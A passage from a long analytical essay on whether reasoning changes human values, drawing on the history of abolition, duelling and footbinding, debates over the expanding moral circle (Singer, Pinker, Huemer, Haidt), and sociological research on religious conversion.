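Slaveholders could also remove a contradiction in their views. Southerners who said that masters looked after their workers better than employers did had to explain why only Black workers should have masters. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer who made this argument, concluded that white workers should have them too. In *Cannibals All!* (1857) he claimed that about nineteen people in twenty had a natural right to guardians or masters, and so in effect a right to be slaves.

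Few white Southerners wanted to go as far as Fitzhugh, but his position was more consistent than theirs. An abolitionist would not have persuaded him by asking how he would like to see white people enslaved, because he was in favor of it.

Christian premises could also lead a sincere person to defend slavery. Jacobus Capitein, born in Africa and enslaved as a child, became a minister of the Dutch Reformed Church and published a popular defence of slavery in 1742. He wanted to preach to Africans, but slaveholders kept missionaries away because they feared that baptised slaves would have to be freed. Capitein therefore argued that the gospel promised freedom of the soul, not of the body. If souls matter far more than bodies, as most Christians of his time believed, it was reasonable to accept slavery in exchange for the chance to convert slaves.

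### Duelling and footbinding

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had publicly accused him of dishonesty and refused to apologise. Wellington fired first and missed, and Winchilsea then shot into the air. Duelling was against English law, Christian teaching and Wellington's own inclinations. If he had killed Winchilsea, he would have had to stand trial before the House of Lords. He fought anyway because a gentleman who ignored such an insult lost his honour.

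The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah uses this duel in *The Honor Code* to explain how moral revolutions happen. Critics had given good reasons against duelling for centuries, with almost no effect. Appiah argues that duelling declined because the code of honour changed. Once merchants, lawyers and other self-made men began to fight duels, the custom no longer distinguished an aristocrat, and newspapers and cartoonists mocked it. Duelling soon died out, although one English gentleman killed another in a duel as late as 1852.

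Appiah gives a similar account of footbinding in China, where families had crushed the feet of young girls for nearly a thousand years to make them marriageable. Reformers such as Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that the custom made China an object of ridicule abroad. In one conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must refer to successive generations of girls, because older women with bound feet were still alive in 1919.

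Footbinding could end this fast without parents wanting anything new for their daughters. A family that stopped on its own risked leaving a daughter unmarried, however much the parents hated hurting her. Members of the anti-footbinding societies removed that risk by agreeing to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to let their sons marry women with natural feet. For many families footbinding had been an instrumental value, a way to get a daughter married, and they dropped it when it stopped serving that purpose.

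Davis admires Appiah's book but thinks it underrates moral argument. He doesn't see where the new code of honour among British gentlemen came from, and suggests that the old objections to duelling became effective as the class system changed. Kang's warnings about weak offspring and foreign competition also seem to have been new. Davis's objection is stronger for slavery. The first antislavery societies date from 1775, and large numbers of people first met antislavery arguments in the late 18th century. Quakers and Methodists had also changed the arguments by treating slavery as a sin that required immediate repentance, in a culture that had become more sensitive to cruelty. So Appiah can't treat these as old arguments that had been failing for centuries.

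Davis accepts part of the thesis. British workers came to resent slavery because it dishonoured the manual labour they lived by, which helps explain why so many signed the petitions. But that is also a moral argument about the dignity of work, and it persuaded people whose own dignity was at stake.

### Might abolition never have happened?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, draws on Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable. Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses the unusual circumstances after the American war, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made while values were unsettled.

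Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the 19th century were very unlikely, given the world of the 18th. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he makes the more careful claim that modernisation would not have brought them about by itself. He believes that slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century, since owners have used slaves as servants, soldiers and officials as well as field hands. He also thinks that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. He considers the start of a lasting movement the improbable step, and its success much more likely after that.

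The summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast page adds that if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have appeared, and only one did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because such a movement may have needed cheap printing, a large literate public and a parliament that accepted petitions, and these may have come together only once. After 1807, Britain also used its navy and diplomacy against other countries' slave trades, so later movements can't count as independent.

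Even so, the history is evidence against the view that intelligent people reliably revise bad values when they reflect. If Brown is right that thoughtful people usually saw something wrong with slavery, then reflection often led them to the correct judgement but changed almost nothing. If they mostly accepted slavery, as the philosophers on Davis's list did, then they often reflected without reaching that judgement at all. Neither possibility makes the case against slavery arbitrary, since people can need luck to discover something true. But a society that needed a lost war, a prize essay and a dissenting sect to act on a moral truth might easily never have acted on it.

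### What changed people, and what changed the law

Much of what changed the law had little to do with anyone's values. Parliament banned the slave trade soon after the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806 and a ministry containing several abolitionists took office for other reasons. It passed emancipation after the Reform Act of 1832 brought in new members and weakened the slaveholders' allies. Even then, the new members bought the slaveholders out, which respected the owners' belief in the sanctity of property without changing it. But moral argument had sustained an abolitionist lobby for nearly fifty years, and without that lobby neither political change would have helped the slaves.

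Prior standards best explain the early Quaker converts, because Woolman asked them to live by principles they already professed. New information was the main cause of change for Clarkson and for readers who learned about the *Zong* or saw the plan of the *Brookes*. Social influence was at least as important for the Quakers who held out until they faced expulsion, and it is the main explanation for the end of duelling. Self-justification mostly worked against change, since owners had a strong motive to believe that their slaves were content. Unreasoned change hardly appears in this history. Clarkson's sleepless nights are a possible example, but he lost sleep over something he had good reason to believe.

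The best evidence for moral insight comes from American abolitionists who were losing the argument over scripture. Their opponents could point out that the Bible regulates slavery and never condemns it outright, and Ryrie concedes that they had the stronger case in debate. Some abolitionists answered that they knew slavery was wrong by immediate moral consciousness, whatever the text said. One minister said in an 1860 sermon that "slavery is not to be tried by the Bible, but the Bible by freedom". These people gave up part of their highest authority rather than their judgement about slavery, as one would expect if they had seen for themselves that it was wrong. But they had also grown up believing that God is loving and that the gospel is good news for the oppressed, so they may have kept the standard they cared about most and used it to overrule the others.

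## Has moral concern widened because people reasoned?

Slavery is one of many practices that most people once accepted and now condemn. The 19th-century historian W. E. H. Lecky thought such changes followed a pattern. He wrote that people's benevolence at first takes in only the family, then a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Today this would be called a widening *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. If reasoning has widened the circle on many issues and in many countries, then intelligence has changed human values on a large scale, however much luck the antislavery campaign needed.

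### Singer's escalator

The best-known account of how reasoning could do this comes from Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution gave our ancestors a tendency to help their relatives and anyone who returned favours.
2. Once they could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining herself. A woman who takes other people's nuts but guards her own has to say why the two cases differ.
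3. The group won't accept "because it benefits me". She needs a reason that anyone could use, for example that the best warriors deserve more nuts. Even if she is insincere, she will have to accept fewer nuts when her fighting skills decline.
4. People who argue like this learn to see their own interests as one set among many in the group.
5. They can then see their group as one among many. "Because it is my society" has the same fault as "because it is me".
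6. "Because it is my species" is no better, so the circle should widen until it includes every being that can feel.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on can't tell in advance where it will take them. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened Euclid's geometry at a theorem he thought impossible, and followed the proofs back until he had to accept it. In the same way, people who start justifying themselves to their neighbours may end up committed to the interests of strangers.

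The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. Singer lets parents favour their own children as long as they accept that other parents may do the same. A patriot can defend favouring compatriots in the same way, by saying that everyone should put their own country first. This rule names no particular country, so it passes the test that "because it benefits me" fails.

Singer would ask what supports the patriot's rule. If the rule makes life better for everybody, then the real standard is everybody's interests. If it is only a preference, it deserves no more weight than other people's preferences. The patriot might call it a moral truth that holds whatever anyone wants, but in 1981 Singer found such truths too mysterious to believe in, though he was more open to them by 2011. Singer's reply assumes that preferences should be weighed impartially, which the patriot denies. So logic alone doesn't take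 anyone from step 4 to step 5.

Experience might widen moral concern. Suppose a man says that foreigners matter less because they are stupid and disloyal, and then works beside some who are neither. He has to find another relevant difference or admit that there isn't one. If he admits it, his concern has widened because he applied standards he already held to new information, and he needed no moral insight.

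Singer doesn't expect everyone who follows the argument to act on it. He notes that 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and that many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors. Individuals feel only some discomfort at being inconsistent, and can relieve it through hypocrisy or by losing interest in the subject. He thinks reasoning has a stronger influence over generations, on what a community can defend in public. If so, experiments that follow people for a few weeks could miss most of the effect of reasoning.

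### Are cleverer people less cruel?

In *Decline of Violence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) links a similar argument to evidence about intelligence. Someone who wants to persuade others not to hurt him has to give reasons, and because "me" and "you" are logically interchangeable, he commits himself to not hurting them. Pinker applies this only to reasoners who care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and can follow their reasoning.

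Pinker then points to the *Flynn effect*, the rise in intelligence-test scores throughout the 20th century. An average person of 1910 would score about 70 by today's norms, which set the average at 100. The gains are mostly in abstract reasoning, and Pinker thinks longer and better schooling is a likely cause. He adds that people who reason better commit fewer violent crimes and cooperate more in experimental games, and that better-educated societies have fewer civil wars. *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, published in *Reason* magazine, goes further, arguing that better abstract reasoning has made people better at moral reasoning about strangers.

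Rising test scores can explain only part of the history, because murder in Europe has been falling since the Middle Ages, long before the scores rose. Pinker credits literacy, cities and travel for earlier progress. In his longer work, according to The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms*, reason is only one of five historical forces, alongside the power of the state, commerce, "feminization" and cosmopolitanism. A strong state can cut the murder rate without making anyone care more about strangers. A lack of reasoning ability is also unlikely to explain the contempt for other races that Pinker cites from Theodore Roosevelt and the young Winston Churchill, since both men were exceptionally well educated for their time.

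The best evidence for a link in individuals comes from *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), one of the studies Pinker cites. Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale used data on 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 were more opposed to racism and more in favour of working women at 30, and their education explained only part of the difference. They may have reasoned their way to these views. They may also have been quicker to learn the views of educated people around them, which were liberal in Britain in 2000. Separating the two explanations would require a similar study in a society whose educated people defend racial hierarchy.

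### Huemer's argument from convergence

If people reasoned their way to a wider circle, they might have discovered something true. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that they did. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting each person's dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. His argument can be put in four steps:

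1. Over the centuries, societies across the world have moved towards liberal values on many separate issues.
2. If there are moral truths that people can perceive, even dimly, their moral beliefs should slowly converge, as beliefs about the age of the Earth have.
3. If moral beliefs came only from genes, emotions and culture, it would be a huge coincidence for them to move in the same direction on so many issues.
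4. So the best explanation is that liberalism is at least roughly true and people have been finding this out.

Huemer supports the first step by listing the decline of war, murder, torture and slavery, and the spread of democracy and votes for women. He supports the second by describing how moral discovery might work. In any period, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors. They tend to be thoughtful, so they are often influential writers or leaders. Once they have moved opinion a little, the next generation can notice more errors. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but excluded atheists, and later reformers extended it to them.

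To support the third step, Huemer points out that genes can't have changed fast enough to end racial segregation in the 1960s. An economic explanation of the end of slavery, even if it worked, wouldn't also explain votes for women or the end of torture.

Each of the first three steps can be disputed. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, accepts that values have changed but doubts that they vary less around the world now than thousands of years ago. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, says the trend looks smoother to people who choose their examples from a Western perspective, though he accepts that there is a trend to explain.

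If convergence counts as evidence of truth, the second step also supports values we now reject. Cofnas (2019) argues in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that hunter-gatherer societies were fairly equal, at least among adult men, but that hierarchical and warlike societies destroyed or absorbed them after the invention of farming. For thousands of years, much of the world moved towards hierarchy. A philosopher in ancient Babylon could have used Huemer's argument to argue that kings and slavery were just. Huemer could answer that power spread those values while reasoning spread ours, but he would need evidence for this beyond the convergence itself.

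Critics have mostly attacked the third step. Hopster argues that the changes on Huemer's list influenced one another, so they aren't separate coincidences. Countries that trade and share technology come to live in similar ways, face similar problems of cooperation and copy each other's norms. Powerful countries can also impose change, as Britain did when it used its navy against other countries' slave trades. Selection among societies is another possibility, since societies whose members cooperate with outsiders may grow richer and attract imitators. *Moral Teleology* uses cultural evolution of this general kind to explain welcome moral change, and rejects the realist explanation.

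Cofnas offers a simpler reason why the changes fit together. Most people don't want to be beaten, enslaved or ruled by force, and they resist when they have a chance of winning. Liberal rules protect them from the powerful on every issue at once. As violence becomes rarer, it shocks people more, and they empathise more easily with its victims. This explanation could hold whether or not liberalism is true.

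### Security and prosperity

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give more weight to the conditions people live in. As Cofnas summarises their theory, human moral psychology responds to signs of threat. For our distant ancestors, strangers could bring disease, violence and competition for food, but also trade and marriage partners. People therefore restrict their concern to their own group when they sense danger, and can extend it when they feel safe. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell argue that good institutions make wider concern possible by providing security, and that people can then question and revise moral rules.

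Cofnas objects that men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men took them for a dangerous foreign tribe. He thinks oppressed people often win concern by protesting and bargaining for it. Buchanan and Powell point out that this can't be the whole explanation either, because concern for animals has grown and animals don't organise.

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use surveys from about 80 societies to argue that people who grow up taking survival for granted put more value on free choice, tolerance of minorities and equality for women. Because people form these priorities when young, societies change largely as younger generations replace older ones, and few individuals need to reason their way to the new values.

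Huemer argues that prosperity doesn't explain why moral concern widened, because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure and yet oppressed everybody else. But a pattern that holds between societies need not hold within them. *Testing Moral Progress* gives the example of fertility, which is much lower in rich societies even where rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number of children. And although a medieval duke had plenty to eat, he lived among armed rivals and owed his position to the hierarchy.

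A survey of 36 countries fits the theories about security fairly well. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2023), Kelly Kirkland and colleagues asked people how much moral concern they felt for beings ranging from relatives to foreigners and animals. People had smaller moral circles if they trusted others less, thought their society was breaking down or saw more economic inequality around them. Official measures of inequality did not predict the size of people's moral circles. These are correlations, so wider concern might produce trust rather than result from it. But the young Israelis who rated benevolence lower during the 2006 war than after it fit the same pattern.

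### Does reasoning come first or afterwards?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning produces many moral judgements. He and his colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said at once that this was wrong. Many mentioned the risk of an abnormal child or of emotional harm, although the story rules out both. When reminded of this, they often said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt concludes that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and people find reasons for them later. But he allows that one person's arguments can trigger new intuitions in someone else.

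In *How Do Morals Change?* (2010), which Singer discusses in his 2011 afterword, the psychologist Paul Bloom replied that people must have used reason to overcome a racial bias they had from infancy. Babies as young as three months prefer faces of the race they know best, and the bias remains strong in older children. Yet adults across the world now accept that racial discrimination is wrong and support laws against it. This shows that people can override an early bias, but most of them could have done so without reasoning, because a child who grows up where racism is shameful can simply learn that it is wrong. It is more plausible that reasoning changed the minds of the people who first argued against racism, when that view was unpopular.

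Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether reasoning can change the judgement that Haidt studied. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), they gave people the story of Julie and Mark with either a strong or a weak argument in the couple's defence. The strong argument said that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding, which contraception had ruled out in this case. The weak one said that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. People who had two minutes to think found the behaviour more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one, but those who had to answer immediately were no more persuaded by the strong argument.

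The quality of the argument mattered, which it should not have if people reasoned only to justify intuitions they already had. But this was one experiment on an invented case, with nothing at stake and a good argument supplied. It shows that reflection can change a moral judgement, but not that it often does in ordinary life.

Reasoning can also narrow concern. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, observes that people have used it to rationalise racism and the Holocaust. She adds that people who already know a practice is wrong may go along with it because their group expects them to. Such people need a reason to act differently *as members of the group*, such as national honour.

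### Did the circle widen at all?

The essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that Lecky's pattern appears only if we leave out everything that lost moral standing. The ancient Greeks took their gods' wishes seriously and consulted oracles about affairs of state. In one of Herodotus's stories, a messenger meets the god Pan on the road and passes on his complaint that he is neglected, and the city makes amends. Greek and Roman families made offerings to their dead and kept the land that held their graves. Modern people sell the family house when prices are high, and many can't name their great-grandparents.

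Most of these losses look like changes in factual belief. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, not because they had grown kinder. Similarly, someone who stops sacrificing to Pan because he thinks Pan doesn't exist has not become callous towards gods. By the same reasoning, the end of witch trials can't count as a widening of concern.

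The dead are a harder case because nobody doubts that they existed. If people once fed their ancestors because they thought the dead were hungry, new beliefs explain why they stopped. But a person can ignore a grandfather's clear wishes about his estate because those wishes have come to matter less, without any change in belief about him. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* argues that losing concern in this way may even be an improvement, if the concern had extended to things without interests. It also points out that women were rarely entirely outside the circle of moral concern. Much of what people call widening consisted of giving more weight to those already inside.

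Gwern's other examples suggest that the circle of moral concern can shrink and grow again. Judicial torture declined in parts of northern Europe, came back when states revived Roman law, and was later abolished. Learned lawyers brought about the revival, which is some evidence against the view that scholarship makes people kinder. The Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American prisons in 2008, and television comedies joke about such abuse.

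The persecutions of the 20th century narrowed moral concern much more suddenly. German Jews had gained full legal equality by 1871. The Nazis took away their citizenship in 1935 and went on to murder about six million Jews across Europe, although Germany was one of the best-educated countries in the world. In occupied Poland, Nazi posters linked Jews with lice and typhus. Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that such propaganda would be effective because it presents neighbours as a source of disease. Pinker treats the violence of those decades as a temporary peak in a long decline, and Huemer could blame it on bias. But if Huemer attributes every widening to people seeing the truth and every narrowing to bias, no history could count against his explanation.

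Farmed animals are the largest group whose treatment has become worse. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in crowded sheds. It's unclear whether people care less about these animals than they used to, since few societies ever gave a chicken's interests much weight. Many people seem to care more than their great-grandparents did but buy food that causes far more suffering, much like the ethicists who condemned eating meat but still ate it. Pinker's two conditions help explain this. A chicken cares about its own well-being, but it can't argue with a farmer or threaten him, so he never has to justify to it how he treats it.

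### Reasoning as one cause among several

Despite these exceptions, legal protection and declared concern cover far more people than they did in 1750. Reasoning can't be the main cause everywhere, because educated people lived comfortably with slavery and torture for centuries, and concern has shrunk quickly where people felt threatened. But reasoning does more than justify changes afterward. Readers in Paxton and colleagues' study responded to the quality of an argument, and reformers who opposed a popular custom could not simply have absorbed their views from the majority.

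The history best supports the view that reasoning was one cause of wider moral concern, but that it depends on good conditions. People have to feel safe enough to listen, and it helps if those they exclude can demand an answer. Mostly, people reason by taking principles they already apply to some beings, such as the belief that pain matters, and extending them to others they had exempted. Their existing standards and new information can explain this change. Huemer may still be right that people have also perceived moral truths, but the trend is little evidence of this, since it would probably look much the same if they had not.

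## Do people join a religion for its doctrine or for the people in it?

While the reformers who widened the moral circle usually argued about one practice at a time, a religious convert may adopt a whole way of life at once, with new views about what God wants, whom to marry and what to do with money. If people convert because a religion's teachings persuade them, conversion is a common example of reasons changing values on a large scale. But since the 1960s many sociologists have argued that people mostly join a religion because they have grown close to its members, and accept its teachings later.

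### Seven conditions for conversion

In 1959 a missionary from Korea arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. She belonged to the movement of Sun Myung Moon, later famous as the Unification Church, whose followers expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied her American converts from early 1962 to mid-1963, when there were 21 of them. They concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

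1. *Tension*: the person has felt acutely frustrated for a long time, for example by a bad marriage or a failed ambition.
2. *A religious outlook*: the person looks for religious answers to problems, not psychiatric or political ones.
3. *Seeking*: the person finds the ordinary churches inadequate and is searching for something better.
4. *A turning point*: the person meets the group just as a job, a course of study or some other part of life has ended or failed.
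5. *A bond with a member*: the person becomes fond of at least one believer, or already is.
6. *Weak ties to outsiders*: nobody close to the person is in a position to object.
7. *Intensive interaction*: the person spends time with members every day.

Lofland and Stark thought that each of these conditions reduced the number of possible recruits. The first six were enough to make someone sincerely profess the faith, but people gave up their time, money and homes for it only if they also had daily contact with members.

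The missionary, called Miss Lee, first won over a young housewife, Bertha. Bertha's friends Minnie Mae and Alice followed, as did Alice's husband Merwin and Elmer, who worked with Merwin at a plywood factory. All five professed the faith for many months but did not devote their lives to it until Miss Lee moved into Alice and Merwin's house.

In several cases affection clearly came before belief. Lester, a graduate student, entrusted his life to Miss Lee but for some weeks afterwards could not reconcile her doctrine with his intellect. Miss Lee recalled that when she first met Moon's followers in Korea, she loved being among them but "could not agree with the message intellectually". Lofland and Stark wrote that conversion was, in a manner of speaking, "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

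They had full information on only 15 converts, and a model with seven loosely defined conditions will fit 15 people fairly easily. The condition of tension, for instance, covered both Merwin's bankruptcy and Elmer's inability to speak above a whisper. To test the model, researchers needed to study other religions and, above all, people who did not convert.

### Friends and strangers

Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge extended the argument to other groups in *Networks of Faith* (1980), with the Mormons as their best-known example. In *The Basis of Mormon Success*, Stark (1998) reports from church records that about one in a thousand missionary calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with half of the meetings missionaries arranged with someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Stark concludes that ordinary members do most of the recruiting and that missionaries mainly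 instruct people whose friends have already interested them. According to the blog post *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), Mormons were advised to play down religion while befriending outsiders and to mention their faith only later.

Comparing the conversion rate of 1 in 1,000 among strangers with the rate of 1 in 2 among people who meet missionaries at a friend's house exaggerates the effect of friendship, because people who agree to such a meeting are already curious. Suppose that one in a hundred of a Mormon family's non-Mormon friends agrees to meet the missionaries, and half of those convert. Then 1 in 200 of all the friends converts, which is five times the rate for strangers rather than 500.

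Strangers also brought in many of the earliest Mormons. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) covers 166 early members in Kirtland, Ohio, whose introduction to the church is known. About 47 per cent said they had heard of it through missionaries or printed materials, though some may already have known members.

*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested all seven of the model's conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. Snow took part in its American branch for a year and a half, and he and Phillips analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Of the 330 that gave enough detail, 82 per cent came from people recruited by friends or relatives. Only 22 per cent clearly came from people who had a religious outlook before they joined, so neither that outlook nor religious seeking could be necessary for conversion to this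 movement.

Weak ties to outsiders were not necessary either. Nichiren Shoshu taught its members to blame themselves for their misfortunes, and some got on better with their families and roommates after joining. It also encouraged them to keep their outside friends as possible recruits. Of the seven conditions, Snow and Phillips kept only bonds with members and intensive interaction.

### People who did not join

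Even if a high share of a movement's recruits had friends in it, that doesn't show that the friends led them to join. Most members of Nichiren Shoshu presumably also had friends who never chanted. Friends may explain how people hear of a religion better than why they accept it. To separate the two, researchers have to compare converts with people who didn't convert.

Max Heirich (1977) compared tension among Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement within their church with tension in a matched sample of people outside the movement. Many of those who had joined said they had been under great stress beforehand, but Greil and Rudy (1984) report in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* that they did not differ significantly in this from the matched sample. Snow and Phillips had no such sample for Nichiren Shoshu, but they noted that personal problems are common. In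 a 1957 survey of American adults, about 41 per cent reported marital problems and 75 per cent had found it hard to bring up their children.

The sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who came into contact with the Unification Church in Britain. According to BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, her 1978–79 surveys covered 224 members, 217 people who attended the church's workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. In *Religious Movements* (1986), a review of the field, Barker reports that 90 per cent of those who attended a workshop did not join, and that most of those who joined left within two years. She concluded that brainwashing could not explain why people became members.

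Her figures also show that friendliness alone was not enough to convert most guests. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), members at the workshops never left a guest alone and showered everyone with compliments, yet no more than one guest in ten joined. Barker also found that those who joined differed in some of their beliefs and feelings from both the other guests and a control group.

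One could reply that two days of compliments can't compete with existing friends, since Lofland and Stark claim that people convert when their ties to members outweigh their ties to outsiders. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter (1980) found support for this claim in another study of Unification workshops. Guests who considered joining but decided against it had more outside ties than those who joined. The joiners also had a stronger need for company. This evidence is better than most because it compares people who had all heard the same message.

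A newly married student in Lofland and Stark's study grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to accept their teachings, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he came in crying and announced that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. He lost the last of his belief only months later. If doctrine alone had determined whether he stayed, he should have stayed for as long as he believed it.

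Outside friends discourage conversion only if they disapprove of it, so the Nichiren Shoshu converts who kept their outside friends need not contradict this claim. A husband who thinks chanting is harmless, for example, gives his wife no reason to choose between him and the group. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including Lofland and Stark's, and found weak or broken outside ties in six. These were mostly groups that the public regarded as deviant and that asked recruits to give up their jobs and families.

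Greil and Rudy found bonds with members in eight of the ten cases. The exceptions were a study of Mormons and one of a UFO cult whose teachings discouraged close ties. They were generous in counting intensive interaction as important in all ten. Their summary table records no evidence of it for the Mormons, and they counted the UFO cult because it demanded great commitment, although its members were not encouraged to spend much time together. Active members of almost any religion also see a lot of one another, so intensive interaction among people who have joined is weak evidence that it converted them. The comparisons within workshops are stronger evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

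### The case for doctrine

Lofland and Stark themselves thought prior belief played a modest part in conversion. All their converts had already believed that spirits intervene in the world and that everything exists for a purpose, but their other beliefs had differed a good deal. Many had not been fundamentalist Christians or expected the world to end soon.

In nearly all of their cases, Greil and Rudy found some leaning towards the group's beliefs before people joined. Among the Levites, a breakaway Mormon group, more than 95 per cent had looked for religious answers to their problems before encountering the group. In an occult group called the Church of the Sun, two thirds of members had already read at least one book on the occult. Greil and Rudy warn against giving this finding too much weight, since any two world views have something in common if you look hard enough. The Church of the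 Sun figure would be more informative if we knew how many of the members' neighbours had read such books.

Stark explains the pull of familiar beliefs by arguing that people prefer a new religion that lets them keep as much as possible of their *cultural capital*, the knowledge and habits they have spent years acquiring from their culture. A Christian who becomes a Mormon keeps the Bible and adds the Book of Mormon, while one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to set the Bible aside and start on the Bhagavad Gita. Stark says this is why, in Christian countries, the great majority of people who join one of the two choose the Mormons.

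Stark tests the idea by comparing Mormons with Jehovah's Witnesses, who ask Christians to learn even less. In Europe, the Witnesses outnumber the Mormons by 3.4 to 1, as he predicts, but in Latin America the Mormons outnumber the Witnesses by 2.3 to 1. Stark answers that many Latin Americans have little Christian culture to lose (in surveys from 1990–91, 56 per cent of Brazilians believed in reincarnation) and that the Book of Mormon gives the Americas a sacred history. He may be right, but he has to reinterpret the region's Christianity to keep his theory, and he also says that the Mormons sent an unusually large share of their missionaries there.

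Even if the theory is correct, familiar beliefs make some religions easier to join but don't give anyone a reason to join them. A Christian gives up little by becoming a Mormon, but nothing in ordinary Christianity requires it, and most Christians who meet Mormons don't convert.

Some people seem to convert mainly through ideas. The UFO cult's recruits rarely had close ties to members before they joined, and got little support afterwards. But most had been exploring similar ideas for years and saw joining as the next step in their search, so their basic outlook may have changed very little. In 1981 Lofland and Norman Skonovd described six patterns of conversion. In the one they called intellectual, a person studies a religion privately and has little contact with believers. A famous example is the philosopher Edith Stein, who was born into a Jewish family and had given up her faith. By the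 usual account, she decided to become a Catholic in 1921 after reading the autobiography of St Teresa of Ávila. Yet she read it at the home of a Christian friend, who became her godmother, and she had admired the faith of other friends for years.

People can also join for reasons that have little to do with doctrine or friendship. Mormon missionaries first reached Britain in 1837, and by 1850 the church had more than 30,000 members there. Stark points out that its meeting halls had free seats, while most British churches charged pew rents that the poor could not afford. The church also chartered ships to America and lent people money for the journey. Many joined expecting to emigrate, but Stark thinks few were cynical, and once they lived among other Mormons they became models of devotion. For some, the church may have begun as a means to a better life and become something they valued for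 its own sake.

### Newer studies

Later research has mostly supported the importance of personal ties. Everton's *Networks and Religion* reviews several examples. David Smilde (2005) found that most converts to evangelical Christianity in Venezuela came to it through people they knew, though other factors sometimes mattered. Marc Sageman (2004) found that 83 per cent of recruits to the global Salafi jihad, the violent movement that includes al-Qaeda, joined through a social tie. He concluded that anger at American policy may have enlarged the pool of possible recruits, but that generally only those with a tie to the movement joined.

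China is a disputed exception. Carsten Vala and Kevin O'Brien (2007) argued that its illegal house churches recruit many people outside their members' social networks. Stark and Xiuhua Wang (2015) replied that 90 per cent of rural Chinese Christians first encountered Christianity through relatives, neighbours or acquaintances. That figure covers only how they first heard of the religion, and a neighbour can introduce someone to a doctrine that then persuades them on its merits.

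The internet makes it easier, in principle, to separate the influence of doctrine from that of other believers. Someone can now read a religion's texts for months without meeting a believer, or talk to believers every day without living near any. A useful study would record people's beliefs and contacts from the start, and would include readers who lose interest. If people who only read convert as often as people who also make friends online, doctrine matters more than the older studies suggest.

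### Joining without changing one's values

All these figures count people who joined a group, whether or not their values changed. Snow and Machalek (1983) criticise researchers for treating members as converts, since people can belong to the same group with very different degrees of commitment. One study of Mormon "converts" that Greil and Rudy examined gave no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed. In a Christian group called Crusade House, only about half the recruits had experienced a drastic change. Hare Krishna recruits could be committed to the movement's activities long before they understood its ideas.

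People may also take part in religion simply to keep their standing with others. In a 1979–80 survey, which Everton discusses, about 41 per cent of Black Americans in the rural South went to church a few times a month, compared with 21 per cent outside the South. Christopher Ellison and Darren Sherkat, who analysed the survey, suggest that where the church was the centre of social life, some of these people went just often enough to avoid disapproval.

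Social influence therefore explains membership better than it explains new final values. To show that a value has changed, it would have to survive away from the people who encouraged it. Some cases come close to showing this. Members of the Unification Church took about 11 months to persuade one German woman to leave her flat in California and move in with them. Within two months she was completely dedicated, and she later went back to Germany as a missionary. She may still have depended on the group's approval from a distance, but she was willing to work for its goals where few people shared them. A further test is whether such values last after someone leaves a religion altogether.

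### How converts retell their past

Researchers usually learn about a conversion from the convert, who describes it in the light of the new faith. One member of Nichiren Shoshu told the movement, "I thought I was a saint before I chanted", and said he had since discovered what a rotten person he was. Others found out only after joining that their lives had been a mess. They may be remembering real unhappiness they had refused to admit, or the movement may have taught them to see an ordinary life as miserable. Barker adds that accounts of conversion tend to become more selective over time.

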